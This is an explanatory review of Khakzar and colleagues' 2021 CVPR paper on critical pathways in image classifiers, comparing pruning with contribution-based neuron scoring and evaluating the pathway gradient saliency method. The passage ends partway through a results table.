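# "Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways" (Khakzar et al., CVPR 2021)

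## What question does the paper ask, and what did it build on?

*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) is a computer vision paper about neural networks that classify images. It asks whether a small set of a network's neurons carries the information behind its response to a particular image, and how to find that set. The paper uses the term "pathway" for a set of neurons from all layers that forms a sub-network from input to output for a given input. A critical pathway is sparse and encodes the input information that the response depends on.

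Ashkan Khakzar wrote the paper with Soroosh Baselizadeh, Saurabh Khanduja, Seong Tae Kim and Nassir Navab, all then at the Technical University of Munich, and with Christian Rupprecht of the University of Oxford. They published it in June 2021 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's main venues.

Researchers had usually looked for critical pathways by pruning, which means removing neurons until only a few remain while keeping the output the same. Khakzar and colleagues argue that pruning can leave neurons that had nothing to do with the picture, and that one should instead keep the neurons that contribute most to the output. They also prove that if only the neurons on such a pathway may vary, the network is exactly linear in a small region around the picture. Their method, pathway gradient, uses this result to turn the pathway into a map of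 the pixels that matter. Finally, they claim from experiments that scoring neurons first and then going back to the pixels gives better maps than scoring the pixels directly.

### Neurons, activations and zeros

A convolutional network takes an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. In each layer, small filters slide over the grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers under it by its learned weights and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a new grid called a channel, or feature map, so a layer with 512 filters produces 512 channels. A neuron, in the strict sense, is a single position in a single channel.

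An activation function then turns the weighted sum $z$ into the neuron's activation. The networks here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is $\max(z, 0)$. A sum of 1.7 gives an activation of 1.7, and a sum of −2.3 gives 0.

This is why many neurons are at zero for any one image. A filter responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a bird's eye, and most patterns are absent from most places in most images. Khakzar and colleagues take a positive activation to mean that a feature is in the image and a zero to mean that it is missing. They call a neuron at zero "dead", though elsewhere in machine learning the term usually means a neuron that never activates on any input. Here a neuron can be dead for one image and active for another. Much of the paper depends on reading zeros as missing features, which is a convention as much as a fact. A neuron that would have lowered the score for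 "fig" if active arguably helps that score by staying at zero, but it gets no credit under this convention.

Another tool is the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if one pixel or activation changed very slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass through the layers. No gradient passes through a ReLU whose input sum is negative, so the dead neurons don't contribute to this calculation either.

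### Maps of the pixels that matter

Feature attribution scores each input feature, here each pixel, by how much it matters to the network's output. A saliency map displays these scores as an image. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) point out that the viewer still has to interpret the map to complete the explanation, for instance by concluding that the network relied on a bird's beak.

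The simplest map is the gradient itself, one value per pixel. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, runs the same backward pass but also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, which makes the picture much crisper. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds the channels up and drops the negative values. For VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the resulting map is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells, but it does distinguish between classes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture whether it was explaining "cat" or "dog", while Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal each time.

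A saliency map that looks right is only weak evidence that it explains the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly did, and a map that stays nearly the same after everything the network learned is erased can't be explaining what it learned. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures. Integrated gradients, a method Khakzar and colleagues build on, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores no longer agreed with the original.

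Passing this check is a minimum requirement that, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), even the most naive method should meet. The verdict on guided backpropagation may also be less final than it seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which came out some months after the pathway paper, found that both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass when the tasks are designed to remove confounding factors. Khakzar and colleagues take the harsher view that guided backpropagation merely reconstructs the image.

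Other ways of checking a map also had problems. One is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the output falls, but Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) objected in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. Another is to measure how much of the score lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But a network sometimes does use the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly, and then a correct map scores badly. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that they should first state the conditions a fair division of credit must satisfy, and then look for a method that satisfies them.

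### Dividing the credit

$F(C)$ is the network's output when only the features in the group $C$ are present and all others are set to a baseline value that represents absence. For images, the baseline is usually black. The marginal contribution of feature $j$ is the change in the output when only that feature is removed.

The trouble with marginal contributions is that features work together. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging the marginal contribution of $j$ over all groups of other features it could join. With $N$ features in all,

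$$\phi_j=\sum_{C\subseteq\{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|C|!\,(N-|C|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl(F(C\cup\{j\})-F(C)\bigr).$$

The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $j$. (Khakzar and colleagues print the denominator without its factorial sign. The slip is harmless, since they use the formula only for a case in which every difference in the sum is zero.)

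Nobody can compute this exactly for a picture. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and the number of orderings is 10,000 factorial. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, needs only 20 to 300 gradient computations. It moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

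The scores then sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Averaging the gradient along the whole line also fixes a defect of the plain gradient, which can be zero even when the input has changed the output. For example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, but the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

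Sundararajan and colleagues also give a small example in which the Shapley value and integrated gradients disagree. The output is $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the smaller of two features, with the input at $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ and the baseline at zero for both. Removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each has a marginal contribution of 1, and the two contributions sum to 2, more than the output. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature added changes nothing and the second adds 1, so each scores one half. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), on which $x_1$ is always the smaller feature. The output along this line depends only on $x_1$, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0.

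Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these answers. Khakzar and colleagues use integrated gradients in place of the Shapley value because, with a zero baseline, it equals the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to continuous quantities. That reason is respectable, but integrated gradients can give no credit to a feature that gets half the credit under the Shapley value. This matters when the features are neurons and those with low scores are left out.

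### Earlier searches for paths

Other researchers had already looked for the routes that information takes through a network. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for one path per class in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They kept every filter in the lower layers, which mostly respond to colours and edges that all classes share. In the last six convolutional layers, they ranked the filters for each class by average activation times the size of the gradient, and kept the top 10%, or 52 filters out of 512. Without retraining, the cut-down networks accepted an average of 98.6% of the images of their own class and 11.0% of the images of other classes. Since the ten classes are the same size, about half of the images a cut-down network accepted belonged to other classes.

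Yu and colleagues described the paths of different classes as almost exclusive. Khakzar and colleagues cite them for a related finding, that the active neurons overlap heavily among images of the same class. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' description, but they did not measure it. They averaged over all the images of a class rather than comparing the paths of individual images.

Khakzar and colleagues mainly respond to earlier work that analyzed each image separately. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), Wang, Su and colleagues attached a gate to every output channel of a trained network, a number, zero or larger, that multiplies the whole channel. VGG-16 has about 4,000 channels but some 13 million neurons, so gating channels keeps the problem small. All gates start at 1, and for each image, thirty steps of gradient descent push them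 towards zero while keeping the output close to the original. Wang and colleagues called this distillation guided routing (DGR). The channels whose gates stay above zero are the critical ones, and linked from layer to layer they form the image's critical data routing path.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an average of 13.5% of VGG-16's channels remained, a sparsity (share removed) of about 87%. The network's top prediction stayed the same for every image because the procedure discards any gate setting that changes it, so top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the five highest-ranked predictions, is more informative. It fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%. Two cruder rules, which pruned by the size of the weights or of the activations, had removed only about 11% of the network when the top prediction changed. For ResNet-50, a deeper network,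 Wang and colleagues report that 12.0% of the channels remained.

They also had evidence that these channels were critical. In the full network, switching off the top 1% of each image's critical channels (0.13% of all channels) lowered accuracy on the first guess by almost 34 percentage points. Switching off all the critical channels lowered it nearly to zero.

Wang and colleagues then used the list of gate values to represent each image. When they clustered images from the class "tench", a fish, by these values, one group contained side views of the fish and another contained anglers squatting with their catch. A third group held mostly hard cases, including a rotated photograph. When 400 online workers compared these clusters with clusters made from the network's ordinary activations, they rated the gate-based clusters more consistent in 52% of judgements and the activation-based clusters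 more consistent in 22%.

The fingerprints also helped to detect adversarial inputs, which are images with tiny alterations designed to make the network give a wrong answer. In the early layers, an altered image's route resembled the original's, but in higher layers it diverged and came to resemble a typical route for the attacker's target class. A classifier trained on the gates scored between about 0.88 and 0.92 at distinguishing real images from altered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An earlier method had scored 0.847. These results were for attacks with a randomly chosen target class. When the attack only changed a tabby cat's label to "tiger cat", the original and altered images' routes were hard to tell apart.

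A year later Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, argued that learning gates separately for every image is slow and needs tuning. Their own method needs no training. It works backwards from the predicted class, keeping at each neuron the smallest set of inputs that accounts for at least half of its value. In a small network for handwritten digits, the paths of two classes shared about half their connections, and the paths for 5 and 8 were the most alike. The paths of ordinary test images lay almost entirely within the path of their predicted class, while those of most adversarial images went outside it. Khakzar and colleagues also choose paths by contribution, but they measure each neuron's contribution to the final output rather than to the next neuron along.

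The routes' uses were clearer than their meaning. Wang and colleagues had tested whether the channels mattered to the output and whether similar images had similar routes, but they had not traced a route back to the parts of the image it depended on. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues called the result "more of an activation pattern than a real explanation".

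## Why can a pruned network give the same answer for the wrong reasons?

Take a network $\Phi$ with $N$ neurons and one output of interest, such as the score for "fig". To prune it for an image $x$, one needs a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for every neuron to keep and a 0 for every neuron to remove. Khakzar and colleagues write the pruning objective as

$$\underset{m\in\{0,1\}^N}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(x;\,m\odot a)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|m\|_0\le\kappa .$$

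Here $a$ stands for the activations, and $\odot$ multiplies each one by its entry in the mask. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the pruned network's output is from the original, and $\kappa$ is the maximum number of neurons kept. For VGG-16 at 90% sparsity, $\kappa$ is about 1.3 million, so even a sparse pathway is large.

The formula compares only the outputs, not how the remaining neurons produce them, and with millions of neurons to choose from, many subsets can produce the same number. In the doctoral thesis *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, Khakzar (2023) calls this intuitive and distinguishes the problem from ordinary pruning, which shrinks a network for a whole dataset. A subset that has to match the output on only one image can do so by coincidence, which is much less likely when it has to work on thousands of images.

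### Waking a dead neuron

The weighted sum of a dead neuron is often zero or less because some inputs lower it more than others raise it. If pruning removes the inputs that lower it, the sum can turn positive and the neuron becomes active.

A toy network with four neurons, which is not from the paper, is enough to show the problem:

$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\quad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\quad h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a_1-3a_2),\quad y=h_1+h_2.$$

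For $x=1$, both $a_1$ and $a_2$ are 1. Then $h_1$ is 2, and $h_2$ is dead because its sum is $2-3=-1$. The output is 2, and all of it comes through $a_2$ and $h_1$.

Now suppose we can keep only two neurons. Keeping $a_2$ and $h_1$ gives 2, by the original route. Keeping $a_1$ and $h_2$ also gives 2, because without $a_2$ the sum at $h_2$ is $2\cdot 1=2$. Both solutions are perfect under the pruning objective, but in the second one the whole output passes through $h_2$, which was zero in the full network for the same input.

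Khakzar and colleagues call a pathway undesirable if it contains originally dead neurons that became active because of the pruning. They describe such a pathway as "an artificial construct" and support this with a lemma that a dead neuron has a Shapley value of zero.

Removing a neuron means setting its activation to zero. A dead neuron's activation is already zero, so removing it doesn't change $a^i$. The sums in the next layer are $z^{i+1}=\theta^{i+1}a^i+b^{i+1}$, where $\theta$ holds the learned weights and $b$ the learned constants (biases), so they don't change either, and neither does the output. This is true whichever other neurons of the layer are present, so every difference in the Shapley formula is zero.

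The lemma only covers groups of neurons from the same layer. The earlier layers run as they did originally, so the dead neuron stays at zero. The result would change if groups could mix layers. With all four toy neurons in one pool, $h_2$ has a Shapley value of 1/3, since some groups contain $a_1$ but not $a_2$. So the lemma shows that a dead neuron adds nothing to the response as the full network computed it. This is a sensible definition of "contribution", but it is a choice, and it excludes the kind of intervention that pruning makes.

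### An algorithm built to fail

To show that this can happen in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a greedy pruning algorithm designed to find irrelevant pathways. It starts with all the neurons and estimates how much removing each one would change the output, using the size of the activation times the gradient. It then removes the lowest-scoring neurons, rescores the rest, and repeats until the pathway is small enough.

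At each step, this greedy algorithm removes the neuron with the lowest nonzero score. It skips dead neurons, which score zero and which a normal greedy algorithm would remove first. Each removal changes the sums in later layers, and some dead neurons become active. Because they are still in the network, they can replace the contribution of the removed ones. In the toy network, $a_2$ and $h_1$ tie for the lowest nonzero score. If the algorithm removes $a_2$, $h_2$ becomes active and the output stays at 2.

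An algorithm like this can show that bad solutions exist, but not that pruning methods will find them without being designed to. To show that, the paper uses DGR, the gating method of Wang and colleagues.

In DGR, the gates $\lambda$ replace the zeros and ones of the mask:

$$\min_{\Lambda}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(x;\,\Lambda\odot a)\bigr)+\gamma\sum_{k=1}^{N}|\lambda_k|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lambda_k\ge 0 .$$

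The first term keeps the output close to the original. The second, the L1 penalty, grows at the same constant rate as any gate opens, so a gate closes unless closing it would move the output too far from the original. Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05 and used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9. They let gates rise above 1, up to 10, so that the remaining channels could make up for the missing ones.

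The gate of a dead neuron has no effect on the output, so only the penalty acts on it. With these settings and the usual form of momentum, such a gate falls from 1 to 0 by the 29th of the 30 steps. This suggests that DGR should discard most dead neurons, except those that become active while the other gates are closing.

The gates' starting value also matters. Gates that start at 1 leave the network unchanged at first. Khakzar and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues chose this value without discussing it. Khakzar and colleagues also tried starting the gates at random values between 0 and 1. These random gates halve the activations in every layer on average, but they reduce some more than others. The optimisation then starts from a different network, in which other neurons may already be active.

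### Scoring neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose to leave the network alone, score each neuron by its contribution to the output, and keep the neurons with the highest scores. They have two scores. NeuronMCT (for "marginal contribution Taylor") estimates what would happen if one neuron went to zero:

$$c^i_j=\left|a^i_j\,\frac{\partial\Phi(x)}{\partial a^i_j}\right| .$$

The greedy algorithm uses this same estimate, which extends the slope at the current activation in a straight line down to zero. The estimate needs only one pass through the network, whereas the exact answer would need a separate run for every neuron.

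NeuronIntGrad applies integrated gradients to a layer of neurons instead of the pixels:

$$c^i_j=a^i_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial\Phi(\alpha a^i;\,x)}{\partial a^i_j}\,d\alpha .$$

The integral scales all the activations of layer $i$ together from zero to their actual values, and the experiments approximate it with 50 steps. (The paper writes $\alpha a^i_j$, as if only one neuron were scaled, but the scores add up properly only if the whole layer is.) Both scores contain the activation as a factor, so a dead neuron gets exactly zero on each.

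NeuronMCT scores neurons by the absolute value of their contribution, so a neuron that strongly lowers the output for "fig" can be included in the pathway. NeuronIntGrad keeps the sign, so such a neuron ranks at the bottom under the selection rule as the paper states it.

Each score ranks all the neurons in the network together. Khakzar and colleagues justify this for NeuronIntGrad by completeness, meaning that the scores in every layer add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with that layer set to zero. The scores are therefore in the same units, but layers differ a lot in size. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 has about 3.2 million neurons and the last about 100,000. If the two layers have similar totals, the average neuron in the first scores about a thirty-second as much as the average neuron in the last, so a common ranking favours the later layers.

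In the toy network, both scores pick the original route. But they do so partly because they are approximations:

| Neuron | Activation | Activation × gradient | Exact effect of removing it alone | Exact Shapley value within its layer | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $h_1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

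Removing $a_2$ alone activates $h_2$, which keeps $y$ at 2, so the exact marginal contribution of $a_2$ is zero. The gradient doesn't reflect this because it measures only the effect of tiny changes, and a tiny change in $a_2$ doesn't activate $h_2$. The exact Shapley value splits the credit evenly between $a_1$ and $a_2$, since either can produce the full output without the other. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $a_2$, because $h_2$ stays inactive along the straight line on which $a_1$ and $a_2$ increase together.

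Khakzar and colleagues present the exact marginal contribution and the Shapley value as the proper notions of importance, and the two scores as substitutes that are practical to compute. Yet here only the substitutes find the route that the network used, which is awkward for the paper's argument. One can defend the scores because they stay close to the original computation, but the paper gives a different defence.

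### What the pathways contain

Khakzar and colleagues then extracted pathways from VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images and counted the originally dead neurons in each. At 90% sparsity, about 69% of the neurons in the greedy pathways had been dead, compared with about 8% for DGR with gates that start at 1. Every pruning method they tried selected some dead neurons at 80%, 90% and 99% sparsity. NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad selected none.

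The proposed methods' count of zero dead neurons isn't evidence in their favour, because their formula guarantees that result as long as enough neurons have positive scores to fill the pathway.

The other two figures can be compared with the share of dead neurons in a randomly chosen pathway. That share would be about 40%, since roughly 60% of the neurons in a VGG network are active for a given image, by the estimate in Khakzar's thesis. The greedy algorithm's share is far higher, as one would expect from its design. DGR selects only 8% dead neurons, far below the random share, so it avoids them quite well, though not completely.

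The case against greedy pruning also has a gap. It depends on pathways that contain many dead neurons and still reproduce the output. Khakzar and colleagues say that theirs do, but they give no figures for how close the outputs were. The algorithm as printed also never removes a neuron that scores zero, so it could in principle keep dead neurons that stay inactive, though the paper describes the ones it counted as "now active".

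Khakzar and colleagues next compared the pathways by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons that two pathways share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Among the pruning methods, only DGR with gates starting at 1 produced pathways that clearly overlapped with the contribution pathways. With random starting values, the overlap was smaller. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that the pathways from the published version of DGR still roughly contain the critical neurons, and that this explains why Wang and colleagues found meaningful paths. The NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad pathways differed mainly in the early layers and overlapped more and more towards the final ones.

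In the paper, Khakzar and colleagues argue that pruning does "not necessarily" find critical pathways, but on the conference poster they state without qualification that the pruning objective does not identify them. The results for DGR fit the paper's wording better. Khakzar and colleagues also take the lack of overlap between the paths found by different pruning methods as a sign that many paths satisfy the objective. That conclusion follows if each of those paths reproduces the output.

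### Pictures from the pathways

The dead-neuron count depends on the convention that zero means "missing". Khakzar and colleagues also used a second test, pathway decoding, to examine more directly what a pathway encodes. It relies on feature visualisation, in which the network's weights are frozen and the pixels of an artificial image are adjusted by gradient steps to make the output as high as possible. Without constraints, this tends to produce meaningless noise that gives a high output, so they used standard techniques to keep the images natural-looking, such as requiring the output to stay high when the image is slightly transformed.

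They did this for a photograph of figs. The full network gave general fig-like features. When they restricted it to the neurons active for the photograph, the procedure roughly reconstructed the photograph. At 98% sparsity, the NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad pathways gave only the figs. The pruning pathways gave something like noise, again except for DGR with gates starting at 1.

For a picture of a bird, Khakzar et al. took each pathway's top neuron in the last convolutional layer and visualised it using the whole network. For the two contribution methods, this neuron responded to the bird's eye. For DGR starting at 1, it responded to feathers, and for the other pruning methods, it responded to things unrelated to the picture.

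This is better evidence than the count because the scores don't guarantee it, but it's still a few pictures that a person has to judge. The active neurons alone were enough to bring back the photograph, so some of the success may come from using active neurons, whichever ones they are. A random 2% of the active neurons would have been a useful comparison. The released code, CAMP-eXplain-AI's *PathwayGrad*, lists a random method for choosing pathways, but the paper discusses no such control for the decoded images. Still, the active neurons brought back the whole scene, while the contribution pathways brought back only the figs, which supports the contribution scores.

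### Was it a fair test of DGR?

Wang and colleagues gated whole channels, while the formula in the later paper has a separate gate for each of the $N$ neurons, so Khakzar and colleagues appear to have tested a much more flexible version of DGR than the published one. A channel gate scales thousands of positions together, so it can't keep a dead position while dropping the live ones beside it. Channel gating also uses fewer gates, which leaves fewer ways to reach the right output by accident.

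The published method also had a harder target. It compared the probabilities of all 1,000 classes before and after gating, whereas the later paper's pruning objective uses a single output. So the 8% doesn't apply directly to the paths that Wang and colleagues reported.

In their own ablation test, switching off the highest-ranked critical channels sharply lowered accuracy. Switching off dead channels would have changed nothing, by the same reasoning as in Lemma 1, so many of these channels must have been active and important. The test is weaker evidence about the channels with low gate values, which could still include neurons that were dead until pruning activated them.

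### How far apart are pruning and contribution?

The contrast looks smaller in light of an earlier paper by most of the same team, *Explaining Neural Networks via Perturbing Important Learned Features* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2019). It introduced PruneGrad, a method that first prunes the neurons that affect the output least. PruneGrad scores neurons by the absolute value of activation times gradient, the same score as NeuronMCT. It generally removes about 1% of the neurons at a time and stops once the output has changed by more than a set threshold, which was 15% in most experiments. This reverses the pruning objective by fixing the permitted change in output and removing as many neurons as that allows.

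In ResNet-50, roughly half the neurons were inactive and could be removed in one step. About ten more steps of 1% each reached the limit on permitted change. In practice, Khakzar and colleagues skipped the repeated steps and removed a fixed share of neurons, such as 60%, which they had chosen using 1,000 validation images. So the method they called pruning in 2019 was much the same as the one they contrasted with pruning in 2021.

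DGR is also closer to the contribution scores than it appears from its formula. A gate multiplies an activation, so while the gates are near 1, a gate's effect on the output is the neuron's activation times its gradient. The penalty first lowers all gates equally, and the output starts to drift. If the output falls, the first term of the formula counteracts this lowering most strongly for the gates with the largest positive activation times gradient. When the gates start at 1, DGR therefore initially ranks neurons by nearly the same quantity as NeuronMCT, which probably accounts for much of the overlap. With random starting values, the gradients come from an altered network and this connection no longer holds.

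The dead-neuron problem is easy to fix by removing the dead neurons first and never restoring them, as PruneGrad did. But the pruning objective would still have many solutions among the active neurons. For instance, two active neurons with opposite effects can cancel out, so removing both leaves the output unchanged even if each one mattered.

The two approaches treat the neurons outside the pathway differently. Pruning sets them to zero and tests whether the output stays the same. Khakzar and colleagues choose the pathway's neurons by their contribution scores, then hold the other neurons at their original values, so no dead neuron can become active. Every possible pathway then reproduces the output, even an empty one, so the choice between pathways depends entirely on the scores.

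## How does pathway gradient work, and how did it do in tests?

All pathways give the same output when the other neurons keep their original values, but the gradient at the input differs between pathways, and Khakzar and colleagues use it as a saliency map. Their method, pathway gradient, has four steps:

1. Score every neuron for one image, with NeuronMCT or NeuronIntGrad.
2. Keep the neurons with the highest scores: 30% of them in ResNet-50, 10% in VGG-16.
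3. Freeze all the others at the values they had for this image.
4. Take the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels.

A frozen neuron is a constant, so no gradient passes through it. In effect, the method runs an ordinary backward pass and blocks the gradient at every neuron outside the pathway. If the pathway contains all the neurons, the result is the plain gradient.

Freezing a neuron keeps its value, whereas setting it to zero can deactivate other neurons that are on the pathway. Suppose a pathway neuron has the sum $a_1+a_2-1.5$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 1 and $a_2$ is not on the pathway. Freezing $a_2$ keeps the sum at 0.5, and gradient still flows back to $a_1$. Setting $a_2$ to zero lowers the sum to −0.5, which deactivates the neuron and blocks the gradient to $a_1$. PruneGrad, the team's 2019 method, set neurons to zero.

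The paper and Khakzar's thesis, *Rethinking Feature Attribution*, describe freezing. The README for the code released by CAMP-eXplain-AI doesn't make clear whether the code does the same. Its example creates a "Pruner", calls a pruning function and then generates the map. The names suggest zeroing, but they could be left over from PruneGrad, so anyone reproducing the results should check the code.

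The 30% figure for ResNet-50 also comes from PruneGrad. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) arrived at it in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* by letting the output change by 15% on average. Keeping only 5% of the neurons gave worse maps.

Guided backpropagation also blocks part of the gradient. RectGrad, an even more similar method, lets gradient through a neuron only if activation times gradient is above a threshold. NeuronMCT's rule is almost the same, but it ignores the sign of that product and computes its scores before blocking anything. In 2019, Khakzar and colleagues found that RectGrad's maps were insensitive to randomising the network's weights. They left RectGrad out of the 2021 comparison, though including it would have shown how much these small differences matter.

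### Is a pathway more linear than the whole network?

Khakzar and colleagues justify using a gradient on the grounds that the network is locally linear. A network's activation pattern is the set of neurons that are active for a given input. As long as the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either passes on its sum unchanged or outputs zero, so the network is a linear function of the pixels.

The pattern changes when some neuron's sum $z$ crosses zero. Up to that point $z$ is itself linear in the pixels, so the inputs at which it would reach zero form a flat surface. The distance from the image to this surface is $|z|$ divided by the length of the gradient of $z$. With $z=0.3$ and a gradient of length 10, for example, the distance is 0.03. The nearest surface determines the radius of the largest ball around the image in which the network stays linear:

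$$\hat\epsilon=\min_{i,j}\frac{|z^i_j|}{\lVert\nabla_x z^i_j\rVert_2}.$$

The minimum covers all neurons whose gradient isn't zero. Khakzar and colleagues take this formula from earlier work by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola.

Proposition 4 in the paper states that if all the neurons on a pathway are active, the frozen model has a linear region with a radius above zero. The frozen neurons can't switch on or off, so only the pathway neurons limit the region's size. Each pathway neuron has a positive input sum, so the model's input is a positive distance from the nearest point where that neuron would switch off. The radius is the smallest of these finitely many distances, so it is also positive. Proposition 5 applies this result to the two contribution scores. Both scores are zero for an inactive neuron, so if every score on the pathway is above zero, every neuron on it is active.

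The propositions are true for ReLU layers, but they don't show how large the radius is, and it could be far too small to matter. The same formula also gives the full network a positive radius unless some neuron's sum is exactly zero, which almost never happens with a real image. By the standard of the propositions, then, the original network is nearly always locally linear, although Khakzar and colleagues state on their poster that it "is not locally linear".

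Freezing might still enlarge the linear region. Fewer neurons can switch, and those with high scores tend to have large activations, which puts them further from zero. This is plausible, but the paper reports no radii, and a small example of three neurons (not from the paper) shows that the opposite can happen:

$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\quad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(10a_1-9a_2),\quad y=h.$$

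At $x=1$, all three neurons have the value 1, and none switches off until $x$ reaches 0, so the radius is 1. NeuronIntGrad gives $a_1$ a score of 10, $a_2$ a score of −9 and $h$ a score of 1, so a pathway of two neurons contains $a_1$ and $h$. With $a_2$ frozen at 1, the sum at $h$ is $10x-9$, which reaches zero at $x=0.9$, so freezing reduces the radius from 1 to 0.1.

The propositions also assume a fixed pathway. In practice, changing the image slightly means computing the scores again, and neurons near the cutoff may enter or leave the pathway. This can change the map even where the plain gradient stays the same.

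So the propositions don't show that pathway gradients are more stable than plain ones. A better argument for the method is that it leaves out neurons that contributed little, while the plain gradient includes the sensitivity of every active neuron. In his thesis, Khakzar compares the pathway to LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. The final map still shows sensitivity rather than contribution. In a linear model, for example, the gradient gives each pixel's weight, but the pixel's contribution relative to black would be that weight times its value.

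### Why score neurons instead of pixels?

Khakzar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value of a single pixel doesn't account for how pixels belong together. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after one pixel is removed, so an ideal classifier, they write, would give the same score with or without that pixel, whichever other pixels were present.

The claim that adding a pixel never changes the score can't be literally true. If it were, one could build a picture of a cat from a black image, pixel by pixel, and it would score the same as the black image. A reasonable, weaker claim is that each pixel gets a tiny share of the credit and that a group's value generally differs from the sum of its members' values. Khakzar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which removing patches gave more meaningful maps than removing single pixels.

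Scoring whole objects or parts would be better, but nobody knows in advance which pixels belong together, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Methods that search for the best group need extra rules, such as smoothness, to avoid meaningless masks that happen to fool the network. Scoring a neuron avoids this search, because training has already made the neuron respond to a pattern across many pixels, and its score indirectly measures that pattern. The size of the group depends on the layer. For example, a neuron in VGG-16's first layer covers only 3 by 3 pixels.

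Zero is also a more natural baseline for neurons than black is for pixels. For a ReLU neuron, zero plausibly means that its pattern is absent, whereas a black pixel may be part of a black object. But integrated gradients on a layer starts with all its neurons at zero, a state that real photographs hardly ever produce, so this baseline has problems too.

### Results of the three tests

The first test was the randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues. Khakzar and colleagues replaced the weights of ResNet-50 with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first. After each step, they compared the new maps for 1,000 ImageNet images with the originals, using the rank correlation of the pixel scores and a measure of structural similarity. The pathway maps changed clearly, so they passed. Khakzar and colleagues caution that this test is unfair to Grad-CAM because its maps have so few cells.

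The second, LeRF, removes the least relevant pixels first and measures the change in the output as a fraction of its original value. If the map is good, the output should hardly change. Khakzar and colleagues used the pathway only to make the map and ran the altered images through the full network. They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species photographs, and a small ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10.

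The third, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), addresses Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that altered images differ from those the network was trained on. It removes the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels that are most relevant according to the map, then trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network is still accurate, the map missed features that were enough to recognise the class. Khakzar and colleagues trained each network three times, which took more than 100 runs in total, so they left out ImageNet.

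The table gives the area under each curve. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | LeRF, ImageNet | LeRF, Birdsnap | LeRF, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap | ROAR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.046 | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.269 | 0.728 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.044 | 0.085 | 0.028 | 0.243 | 0.702 |
| InputMCT | 0.043 | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.242 | 0.723 |
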